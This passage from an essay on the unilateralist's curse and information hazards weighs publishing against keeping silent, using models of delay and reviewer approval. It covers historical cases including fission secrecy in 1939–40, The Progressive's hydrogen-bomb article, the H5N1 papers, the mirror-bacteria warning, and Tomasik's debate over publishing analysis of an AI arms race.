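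The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Suppose defenders need one year to prepare, after which the release would be harmless. If four others could also release the information, one author's silence gives a 67% chance that it stays secret for the year. With twenty others, the chance is 14%. The expected benefit of silence is that fraction of the harm, minus whatever other people lose by not having the information during the delay. If nobody is preparing, even a long delay may do little more than postpone the harm, although that still spares the people it would have hurt sooner.

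The author also has to consider who would learn something from publication. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), which examines whether publishing AI research reduces misuse, calls this "counterfactual possession," the extent to which attackers and defenders would get the same knowledge anyway. It warns against considering only the most capable wrongdoers, such as states, because they are the hardest to affect. Many weaker actors could turn a published paper into working software, though very few people outside the research community could have come up with the idea themselves.

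Sometimes, though, defenders are likely to discover the danger themselves. If the misuse would take place on a platform such as Facebook, the company that has to respond employs many AI researchers and is probably the most likely to make the discovery. Attackers would then learn more from publication than defenders would, even if the idea were bound to come out eventually. The case for publishing would be stronger if only the public or a legislature could address the danger, since they are unlikely to discover it themselves.

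A delay can also end at a bad moment. Lewis and colleagues note that information becomes more hazardous if the technique needed to exploit it is about to get much cheaper. A gene sequence that almost nobody can use today may be usable by many people in ten years, and it will still be in the archives. An author should therefore judge the danger over the whole period in which people can find the information.

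Bostrom and colleagues also assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it. A careful author who expects a careless one to publish may doubt this. If he is right that the other author will publish, the benefit of going first is the difference in value between the two versions, plus or minus the effect of publishing earlier. The full value of the warning doesn't count, because the world would have heard about the risk anyway.

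### When people can undo the action or stop the harm

*Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), which is about strategy in the effective altruism movement, argues that great uncertainty is often a reason to avoid or delay decisions that are hard to reverse. Publishing information is one such decision.

Waiting for a second opinion can be worth more than publishing at once, even when an author is the only person with the information. Suppose that, in the original model where disclosures are worth zero on average, his estimate is 0.5. Publishing at once then has an expected value of 0.25. If he instead waits for a second, independent estimate as good as his own, and publishes only if the two combined are favourable, the expected value is about 0.32. He should wait if the delay would reduce the value by less than 0.07, and otherwise publish now. If he could take the publication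 back, he could avoid this choice by publishing at once and withdrawing it if the second estimate was bad.

Reversibility is a matter of degree. An essay that nobody notices may have no lasting effect, even if its author does nothing to withdraw it. An author can also correct an argument that turns out to be wrong, but cannot take back information that a rival government has already read.

A later safeguard can weaken the case for restraint, just as reversibility does. Armstrong bases most of his reply on this point. If a later stage in the model stops nine out of ten harmful projects and lets the good ones through, five agents acting on their naive estimates cause harm about 6% of the time. That is slightly less than the 8% with the corrected threshold, and they lose almost none of the good projects. Armstrong's malaria researcher can rely on a safeguard like this, so restraint would mostly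 waste promising drugs.

He also doubts that one city would start cooling the planet over the world's objections, even if it could afford to. He expects long, tedious negotiations like those over pollution, in which governments would share information and compare their estimates until every powerful country agreed, at least grudgingly. He compares this to the view, associated with the statesman Edmund Burke, that traditions and institutions contain collective wisdom about dangerous tendencies. Courts, markets and universities don't need every participant to reason perfectly, because they set people with different errors and interests against one another.

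This argument is convincing where institutions have faced a problem before. It is less convincing for geoengineering, where Armstrong relies on his sense of what is likely, which nobody has yet tested. He himself makes exceptions for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies.

His example of a possible rare disaster comes from research that gives influenza viruses new abilities. A virus might escape, or terrorists might use the methods. When critics challenged them, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews, reviews by colleagues with similar priorities, and general arguments for pursuing knowledge. These practices developed for ordinary research, and he sees no reason to expect them to work when there is a small chance of catastrophe. The reviewers may also have shared a bias, which more reviews of the same kind would not have removed.

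Armstrong thinks companies must take on the responsibility themselves if they know that corruption has weakened a regulator or that an industry has captured it.

Governments seldom regulate new technologies in advance. Armstrong argues that regulators can probably deal with a harmful product from a small firm afterwards, but a large technology company could give the same product to so many people at once that it became too popular to ban. The large company therefore has more reason to doubt its first judgement. Writing in 2016, Armstrong put future AI, though not the AI of the time, in all three categories.

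Information fits Armstrong's exceptions more often than products do. A regulator can recall a drug or refuse to license it, but to protect against a dangerous paper, an institution has to act before publication or control something readers would need in order to use the information. Screening DNA orders is an example of the second approach, and it makes some biological publications safer. An author who relies on such a safeguard should be able to name it.

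### One approval or two

Decades before the curse had a name, the economists Sah and Stiglitz compared two ways of combining people's fallible judgments in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In a polyarchy, which resembles a market, either of two firms can take up a project. In a hierarchy, which resembles a bureaucracy, two bureaus must both approve it. The polyarchy accepts more of the good projects and more of the bad ones.

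If each reviewer approves a project with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability 2p − p² and the hierarchy with probability p². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is the chance that the two reviewers disagree. Choosing between the arrangements therefore amounts to deciding what to do when one reviewer says yes and the other says no. Suppose a fraction α of projects are good and gain z₁ each, while the rest are bad and lose z₂ each. Reviewers approve good ones with probability p₁ and bad ones with probability p₂. One approval should be enough if

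α z₁ p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − α) z₂ p₂(1 − p₂)

If reviewers are right 84% of the time about both good and bad projects, their accuracy cancels out, and the choice of rule depends only on how often gains and losses occur and how large they are. If a bad disclosure did twenty times as much harm as a good one did good, a single approval would be the better rule only if good disclosures outnumbered bad ones by more than twenty to one.

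This comparison holds the reviewers' standards fixed. In the discussion paper that preceded the article, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) let the reviewers choose their own. Each firm in the polyarchy then sets a higher standard than each bureau, because nobody will recheck its approvals and other firms have already rejected some of the projects it sees. This reasoning is very close to that behind the corrected threshold.

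With fixed standards, a worse mix of projects favours a hierarchy, where everyone must approve a project, over a polyarchy, where anyone can. Higher standards can reverse that ranking. In a worked example where gains and losses are equal and reviewers adjust their standards, the polyarchy does better when fewer than half the projects are good. So letting anyone act may work better than requiring everyone's consent, even when most ideas are bad, as long as people demand stronger evidence before acting. That supports the principle of conformity over a universal veto. But a firm bears the loss from a bad project it takes up, so it has a reason for care that the author of a harmful paper may not have. The example also leaves out losses much larger than the gains.

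Sah and Stiglitz point out that a polyarchy, where one approval is enough, needs no communication because a firm can go ahead on its own. Where one reviewer can veto a project, he has to tell the others that he has rejected it. This helps explain why dangerous information so often falls under the one-approval rule, which applies when people who have made the same discovery never speak.

They also consider a halfway measure, in which firms label the projects they reject so that the next firm can apply a different standard to them. Laboratories could similarly leave a confidential note with a trusted body saying that they had found a result and decided not to publish it. A later discoverer would then know of an actual decision to hold back instead of having to imagine one. In a later article, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz add committees to the comparison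 and ask how much consensus they should require, given that more evaluation prevents some errors but costs more.

### Questions to ask before publishing

An author who has to decide without a formal procedure could start with these questions:

- How many other people could release the information now or soon, and would one release be enough?
- If they have kept quiet, did they do so because they expected harm, or might they have had reasons of their own?
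- Could everyone he has consulted be making the same mistake, and who would be able to notice it?
- How have similar disclosures turned out, using a comparison that a critic would accept?
- What could a hostile reader do afterwards that he could not do with what is already widely available?
- If the author keeps quiet, how long is the secret likely to last, and who will use the time to prepare?
- Who could still prevent the harm after publication, and how?
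- Could he learn more about the size of the danger before deciding? Lewis and colleagues regard uncertainty about a hazard as usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it tends to cost more than overestimating it.

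## What happened when scientists published or kept silent

Advocates of restraint and of openness both appeal to history, but few cases are documented well enough to test their claims. The best documented is the discovery of nuclear fission, because the physicists who argued about publishing it kept their letters and telegrams, and historians later interviewed several of them.

### Szilard's appeal for secrecy

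In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently arrived in England, realised that if a particle striking an atomic nucleus released two more, those might strike other nuclei and start a chain reaction of enormous power. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935, years before physicists had any dangerous results to hide, he proposed that those in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share such results only with one another.

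Leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money, and they found scientific secrecy alien. Szilard had expected resistance, writing that action would seem premature to many people until it was too late.

In January 1939 news that uranium nuclei could split reached New York, where Szilard was now living. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them had wanted to be cautious. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Fermi had left Fascist Italy because its race laws affected his Jewish wife, so he had no more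 sympathy for the dictators than Szilard did. Their disagreement resembles the one in the model, where people want the same outcome but judge the danger differently.

The next step was to find out whether a splitting uranium nucleus released neutrons, which could keep a chain reaction going. Only two groups were doing the right kind of experiment, one at Columbia and the other in Paris, where Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie) worked with Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski.

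Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February. In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, he remembered saying that nobody should publish if neutrons appeared and a chain reaction looked possible. The letter, as Weart summarises it, was much more tentative. Szilard wrote that perhaps steps should be taken to prevent publication, that nobody had reached a definite conclusion, and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his work on fission but not secrecy.

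When no cable came, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. They believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question, so they hurried to be first. In the model, having many others able to publish is instead a reason for caution.

### How the agreement failed

The Columbia physicists had reached the same result independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to withhold the papers. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but after a long discussion he said he would abide by the majority. Szilard and Teller outvoted him two to one, and he asked the journal to delay publication.

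After the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no longer any secret to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released by each fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction could sustain itself. He also thought the French would have to cooperate if the Americans stayed silent, because the Americans would see French results without revealing their own. Fermi reluctantly agreed to let George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, decide.

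While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends tried to recruit everyone else. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew Halban well, cabled him a proposal. Scientists would send papers to journals as usual, so that the date of submission would prove who had been first, but the journals would not print them until publication was clearly safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

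Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, a group in Washington promised to withhold future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined in. Niels Bohr doubted both that fission could produce a devastating explosion and that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he agreed to go along. He complied while keeping his own opinion, as Bostrom and his co-authors would later recommend.

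Joliot's team refused. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and all three men feared that others would publish first, making it harder to raise money for work on nuclear power. They did not expect manuscripts circulating in four countries to stay out of German and Soviet hands. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented agreement promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them, but neither wrote to them about it.

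A press error made matters worse. On 24 February, the news service Science Service had reported that the Washington group had seen neutrons coming from uranium. These neutrons were a harmless side effect, released some seconds after fission, but it later described the French discovery as a confirmation of the American one. The French therefore thought the Americans had already told the newspapers, and replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late." Szilard explained the error and asked again, and Joliot cabled back that he wanted to publish.

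Pegram then decided secrecy was hopeless, without knowing how much support Szilard's friends had won. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of the number of neutrons. Weart reports that it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Both countries then started official research programmes. Weart thinks the paper may also have helped start Soviet work, but he is less sure of that.

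This is the strongest evidence for restraint, because the letters followed so soon after the paper. It is weaker evidence that the programmes would not have existed without the paper. Chemists in Berlin had helped to discover fission. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway stresses that physicists in several countries were pursuing the same lines of research. The French probably brought the first programmes forward, perhaps by months, but nobody can say how many.

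Szilard's plan would have been fragile even if the French had accepted it. If ten laboratories had joined and each had a 90% chance of keeping its promise, there would have been only a 35% chance that all ten did.

### The silence of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing almost as before. Szilard hoped that a new government committee on uranium would impose secrecy. He suggested paying young physicists who held back results, because they had not yet made their names and would lose the most by not publishing. In April 1940 an admiral observing the committee suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

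Szilard had already withheld his own paper on nuclear reactors. He persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was in proof. Then he asked Fermi not to publish a measurement by Fermi and Anderson showing that carbon could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram, who had given up on secrecy a year earlier, asked him to keep the result quiet.

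Weart thinks publishing this measurement might have changed the course of the war. Later in 1940, German scientists measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to a much rarer material, which they never had enough of. The American figure would have shown them their mistake.

But the Germans had other difficulties, including a scientific community that Holloway describes as divided. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what resources he needed, Heisenberg named a sum so small that Speer concluded the physicists were not serious. Historians still disagree about whether Heisenberg misunderstood the physics, didn't want to build a bomb or never gave it his full attention. The American silence left one German mistake uncorrected, but it is much harder to show that correcting it would have given Germany a bomb.

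The next near miss began in May 1940, when Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard a paper that pointed to the easiest route to an atomic bomb, though Turner did not realise it. Szilard implied in his reply that there was an official effort to withhold such papers, though none yet existed, and Turner agreed to delay publication. In June, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley published the first step of the process that Turner had predicted, not having connected their work with the fission problem. A rule to be careful with dangerous results could not have stopped them, because they didn't know that their result was dangerous.

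Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and the protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up the system Szilard had wanted. Breit chaired a subcommittee of the National Research Council, and on his own initiative he asked journal editors to send it every paper related to fission. It circulated the papers by post, released the harmless ones and held back the rest. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks all American research on fission was passing through the committee. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted two letters about the discovery of plutonium, but the details stayed unpublished until after the war, according to a review in Inference (2021).

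Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because France was collapsing and few American physicists still thought secrecy excessive. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit's plan was also better designed. A scientist now had to trust only the editors, who would hold back his competitors' papers as well as his own, instead of trusting every rival laboratory to judge its own papers.

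### Rotblat's change of mind

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, made the same discovery as the French and Columbia groups in 1939. He saw that a chain reaction could lead to an explosion of unprecedented power, assumed that others were doing similar experiments, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues cite him as a possible example of the unilateralist's curse, writing that he "unilaterally triggered" the British bomb project.

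Rotblat may well have influenced his colleagues, but a British project would probably have started without him. Thomson had warned the British government in the spring of 1939, after reading the French paper. Holloway traces the later British decision to a memorandum that two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote in 1940. They showed that a bomb would need far less uranium than people had thought. The government set up a committee of physicists to check their argument, and its report in July 1941 persuaded Churchill to go ahead. Rotblat's earlier silence had also kept little secret, since the French and the Americans published the same finding in the spring of 1939.

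Peierls faced a similar choice over an earlier paper on how to calculate the amount of uranium needed. He had doubts about publishing it but did so anyway. He and Frisch built their memorandum on it, and Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used it for their own calculation in the Soviet Union. The paper therefore helped two future nuclear powers, though the German invasion of 1941 halted the Soviet work. Zeldovich and Khariton had sent their calculation to a journal that year, but it did not appear until 1983, according to Dyakov and Gurevich's *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (2013), a history from the Leningrad institute where much of Soviet nuclear physics began.

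Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. He had come to doubt the estimate that led him to break his silence, thinking he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. In the model, each agent estimates the value of an action once and acts on that estimate. But Rotblat's estimate changed at least twice within a few years, as he learned more about what Germany and the United States were likely to do.

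### What Flerov inferred from the missing papers

One well-known argument against secrecy is that the American silence gave the secret away. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, tried to follow the uranium literature from the front. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that such articles had disappeared from foreign journals and concluded that other countries were secretly building an atomic bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to leading scientists and officials, and to Stalin.

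Flerov was right, but there is little evidence that his letters caused the Soviet project. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter addressed to him. Dyakov and Gurevich report that nobody knows what became of the originals, although one of Flerov's letters reached Sergei Kaftanov, the official in charge of science for the wartime government. They add that Soviet intelligence had the British committee's report by October 1941.

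That report had little effect at first either. The secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap, and the army was trying to stop the Germans from taking Moscow. Holloway says Stalin ordered a study of a uranium bomb in September 1942, after intelligence about German work reached him by another route. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies* likewise attributes the Kremlin's interest to secret reports of British and American efforts. Flerov's warnings may have made officials readier to believe those reports, and the army released him for scientific work in the summer of 1942. But espionage probably mattered much more than the missing papers.

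Igor Golovin, who worked with the head of the Soviet project, gave silence a larger role. He said the Soviets became convinced that the Americans were developing a bomb partly because no American responded when Flerov and a colleague published a discovery about uranium. The remark is third-hand, from a book by Herbert York that Ptak quotes, and it may reflect how Soviet scientists preferred to remember a project that had relied heavily on spies.

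American secrecy also left more direct signs. TIME magazine reported that American scientific publications had adopted "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* was appearing half as often because it had so little new research it could print.

Publication had alerted Soviet scientists too. In February 1941 V. A. Maslov urged a military programme in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* because of recent research, most of it published abroad. When papers stopped appearing, Flerov could infer that the Americans were working on a bomb, but he could not infer useful details, such as what they had learned about carbon.

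### The Progressive's hydrogen-bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government asked a federal court to block publication. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren set out what each side believed.

Morland and his editor, Erwin Knoll, thought citizens needed the information to hold informed opinions about nuclear weapons, and that official secrecy gave the country a false sense of security. They also said Morland had used only public material and that other nations already had the information or could get it. The government replied that the article contained a core of ideas never published, and that bringing scattered facts together could be dangerous even when some of them were public. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had written publicly about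 the hydrogen bomb, supported the government in a sworn statement.

Bostrom and colleagues present the case as an example of the curse. By their account, only four governments were thought to have the secret, and each had decided not to reveal it, until the magazine's staff worked it out and overrode them all. (Warren counted five countries with the bomb.) But those governments had military reasons for silence, so their restraint was little evidence of whether publication would serve the common good. Bostrom and colleagues also describe the staff as accepting that they might help other countries build the bomb and deciding that publication was worth the risk. In court the defendants mostly denied that the article would give such help.

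Warren declined to appoint a panel of experts because he thought it would only add to the opinions he already had. He concluded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people, but that it could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. He saw no reason the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. He distinguished the article from the Pentagon Papers, which Ellsberg had leaked eight years before, partly because the Papers described past events.

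What decided the matter for him was the "disparity of risk." If he wrongly stopped the article, he would damage the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct him. If he wrongly allowed it, he might help bring about a nuclear war. One can write the argument as a rule. Let p be the probability that publication leads to the disaster, and let the disaster be R times as bad as wrongful suppression. Suppression is then the better choice if

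p > 1/(1 + R)

If the disaster is a thousand times worse, a probability of just over 0.1% is enough to justify withholding the information. The rule's weakness is that a censor can justify suppressing almost anything by imagining a bad enough disaster. Here p should be the probability that this publication causes a disaster that would not otherwise happen, so it falls towards zero if the same information is about to appear elsewhere.

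Warren granted the injunction on 28 March. As far as he knew, it was the first of its kind in American history. According to a newspaper report of the time, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, he granted it only after a last-minute plea for voluntary censorship had failed. A brief from the Federation of American Scientists, which urged the two sides to settle out of court, had impressed him.

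The injunction bound the magazine but not the many other people who could find the same sources. Physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator listing public sources for the supposed secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to EBSCO's account of the case. The department also classified a letter to another senator from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had assembled his own description of the bomb. The Madison Press Connection printed Hansen's letter on a Sunday in September. The Justice Department dropped its case the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts to Suppress*. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

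The lawsuit was a clumsy attempt at suppression that created an attention hazard, probably spreading the information further than the magazine could have done alone. People could infer that the article was at least partly correct, since the government would hardly have fought so hard over a wrong guess, and some now had a reason to publish in protest. The effect of Morland's article itself is harder to judge. No hydrogen bomb is publicly known to have been built with its help, but a government that had used it would have no reason to say so. It is just as hard to show that the article produced the informed public debate he wanted.

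In its brief, the Federation of American Scientists had also suggested that recombinant DNA research might someday reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, while raising questions that the public badly needed to discuss.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a rough substitute for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The scientists said their work showed that a pandemic was possible and would help others watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, but critics feared it would also show someone how to cause a pandemic.

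Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government, which had helped fund the research, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both. In December 2011 the government announced that the board had unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The recommendation was not binding, but both journals held the papers while the government looked for a way to give the details to scientists and health officials who needed them. The government did not find a workable one.

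In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the advisory board considered revised versions and voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June. Fouchier also had to get an export licence from the Dutch government, so a second country could have blocked his paper.

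The board had reasons to change its mind. The researchers had clarified what their viruses could do, the government had introduced a new policy for overseeing such research, and the members had heard more about its benefits. But one member, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce the result it did, a worry that also arises when an author chooses his own advisers.

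The reversal is also a reason not to read too much into a vote. A few months earlier, the board had unanimously opposed publishing the details. The paper had since been revised, so the members did not simply contradict themselves. But their votes, like those in Cotra's survey, were far from independent, because the members saw the same briefings and relied on the same experts.

Nobody is known to have misused the papers. The dispute had a clearer effect than the publication, because flu researchers stopped this kind of experiment for a year from January 2012, and the US government suspended funding for some similar work from 2014 to 2017. Quiet publication might have led to neither pause. But the dispute also drew worldwide attention to the two papers.

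### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which did not exist at the time. Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life uses mostly one form of each, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The scientists feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would often fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that few natural predators could control it. It might then spread widely and cause deadly infections in many species.

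"Confronting risks of mirror life" had authors from within the field, including Kate Adamala, who had worked towards making a mirror cell and stopped because of the danger. They wrote that they had been sceptical of the risks at first. The paper recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to support attempts to do so. It did not recommend stopping research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines. A technical report of about 300 pages set out the reasoning.

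Any of the 38, or any other biologist who had thought about the problem, could have issued the warning alone. That makes it a unilateralist situation, though the 38 worked as a group and could check one another's reasoning before publishing. The main argument for silence was the idea hazard, since a warning that an organism could evade almost every immune system might interest someone looking for a weapon. But biologists who saw mirror cells as an exciting scientific goal were already working towards them, and only a warning could give them a reason to stop. The 38 could not have revealed a recipe, because nobody had one, and they thought that building such an organism was at least a decade away.

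Scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 to discuss the risks of mirror cells, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on making them. The committee cannot bind governments or laboratories. No one can yet tell whether the warning has worked, because if its timing estimate was right, no laboratory would have made a mirror bacterium by now even if the warning had never been published.

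### Technical detail and warnings compared

The fission papers, the magazine article and the flu papers all contained technical detail, while the mirror-life publication was mainly a warning. The next table also includes the carbon measurement, the best-documented case in which keeping silent worked.

| Information | Kind of disclosure | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| French fission papers, 1939 | Technical detail that also served as a warning | Joliot's team | Scientists alerted the British and German governments |
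| Carbon measurement, 1940 | Technical detail, withheld | Pegram, at Szilard's urging | German scientists kept relying on their own mistaken result |
| Hydrogen-bomb article, 1979 | Technical detail | The editors, then a judge, then other newspapers | Publication after eight months, with no publicly known misuse |
| Bird flu papers, 2012 | Technical detail | The authors and journals, after an advisory vote | Full publication and a pause in the research |
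| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Warning | 38 scientists | Meetings and a call for a moratorium |

Withholding technical detail seems to have achieved most when a capable rival was likely to get the answer wrong and not discover the mistake, as with the carbon measurement. It achieved less with the hydrogen-bomb article, because several people could assemble much the same account from public sources and were angry enough to print it.

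Scientists' warnings led to very different responses. Thomson, Harteck and Flerov told their governments that an atomic bomb might be possible, and those governments eventually looked into building one. When scientists warned publicly that dangerous mirror bacteria might be possible, the early response was to discuss banning them. Part of the difference may be that a state can aim an atomic bomb at an enemy, whereas a mirror bacterium would threaten whoever released it. The physicists were also writing to governments that were at war or preparing for it. A warning is therefore likely to do more harm when its readers are rivals and the danger would give one of them an advantage.

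### What four cases cannot show

Historians can study the carbon measurement because the Americans eventually revealed it. A scientist who makes a dangerous discovery and never tells anyone leaves no case to study. Suppose scientists try to keep a hundred such discoveries secret, and eighty are never revealed. Historians would know about only the twenty failures and would conclude from them that secrecy always fails.

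The record omits some publications too. Scientists must often have published something that a cautious colleague would have withheld, and because no harm or argument followed, nobody remembers those papers as cases. The cases in the table are well known because people argued over them or because they concerned the most destructive weapons ever built, so they cannot be used to estimate how often publication or silence turns out well.

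The absence of a known disaster after the last three disclosures is especially weak evidence that they were safe. Even if each had carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, which almost nobody would accept, there would have been a 73% chance that none of them caused one. The hydrogen-bomb article and the flu papers could also still cause harm, because they remain available to anyone who learns how to use them.

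Nobody can observe what would have happened if Joliot had agreed to wait, or if Fermi had published the carbon figure. Historians can narrow the possibilities by finding out what else the German physicists got wrong, or when Soviet spies obtained the British report. Such research has changed the story of Flerov's case a good deal, but it cannot settle how the war would have gone.

Even if people knew exactly what would have happened otherwise, they would still disagree about which outcome was better. Those who think the Allied bomb shortened the war may be glad that physicists alerted the British government early, while those who think no country should have had the bomb may wish everyone had followed Rotblat's first instinct. Bostrom and colleagues write that it is perhaps too soon to say whether Rotblat and *The Progressive* made things worse.

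Better evidence would have to come from decisions recorded at the time. Breit's committee kept such a record almost by accident, because it tracked the papers it withheld and expected to publish them later with their original dates. If journals and laboratories today kept sealed records of what they withheld and why, historians could eventually compare those decisions with the decisions to publish.

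## The dispute over publishing analysis of an AI arms race

In December 2013, Brian Tomasik posted an essay on LessWrong about how countries might race one another to build advanced AI. *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Tomasik, 2013), last revised in 2016, is strategic analysis with no technical detail. Tomasik thought publishing it might be risky and, unusually, wrote down his reasons for doing so. In one part, he considers whether people should publicise the subject at all.

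Tomasik expected governments to take control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, because it would matter too much to national security to leave to companies. If governments were hostile to one another, each would be tempted to skimp on safety to finish first, and would be more inclined to use AGI as a weapon. He thought whoever built it first could take over the world. To prevent a race, he suggested working on treaties, ways to verify them and stronger international institutions.

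### The friend's objection

A friend warned him that the argument could backfire. If governments heard about AI arms races, they might take the prospect more seriously and start racing sooner, which would leave less time to prepare and work out how to make AI safe.

Tomasik supports this by citing a footnote in a 2010 article by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had discussed advanced AI with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, and someone asked whether the government might try to prevent the creation of human-level AI or the more intelligent kind that Chalmers calls AI+. The consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. On this reasoning, AI+ would be dangerous for the US government, but "the risks of Chinese AI+ (say) would be far greater." Chalmers added that one might expect an arms race once people understood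 what such AI could do.

The footnote gives the friend some support, since the people at West Point thought of a foreign rival rather than cooperation. But it describes an informal conversation about whether the United States would stop AI on its own, and their reason for saying no would not apply to a treaty under which China also stopped.

The footnote also suggests that military people need little help to think of an arms race, since they worked out the idea for themselves once they were discussing what very powerful AI could do. An author who describes the power of advanced AI but omits the race may therefore conceal very little. A commenter on the original post, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, raised the same difficulty: "One can't warn of the dangers of AI, without bragging of their power."

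Tomasik took the objection seriously and reminded his readers of the unilateralist's curse. If the curse ruled out open discussion, he wrote, people could encourage international cooperation without giving their real reason, since there are many others. That might improve relations between countries, but supporters who didn't know the purpose could hardly work out how to inspect an AI laboratory. Foreign governments might also become suspicious if they later learned that the campaigners had hidden their real reason. The curse alone could not rule out open discussion, because it only raises the estimated benefit an author should require before publishing.

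### Tomasik's reasons for publishing

Tomasik's gut feeling was that talking about AI arms races is not too risky. The revised essay gives five reasons, some much stronger than others.

Tomasik thought the basic idea was hard to contain, because governments and film audiences already knew about super-powerful AI. Two months before his post, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already presented a model of several teams competing to build the first AI. Bostrom was also the lead author of that year's paper on the unilateralist's curse, so at least one advocate of restraint evidently thought race analysis fit to publish. Tomasik's essay was milder than a chapter of the book *Singularity Rising*, which its author quoted in the comments on the post. In that chapter, an imagined American president orders a nuclear attack on China to stop its AI programme.

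But the friend feared that governments would take the idea more seriously. This is an attention hazard, which can arise even when the idea is already in print. Tomasik argues that the hazard is unlikely to be disastrous because all the material was already available. That also limits how much good the essay could do, which he seems to accept, since he judges the upsides and downsides of a mistake to be roughly the same size. If he is right about that, an author doesn't need the extra caution against catastrophe that would be sensible when writing about a pathogen.

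His second reason was that governments can't develop inspections or restrictions for a technology they don't know about. This is true, but someone could brief officials privately. Private briefings are also dangerous, as the physicists' letters to the British and German governments in 1939 suggest. A public essay at least reaches rival governments at the same time, so each can see that the others have read the case for a treaty.

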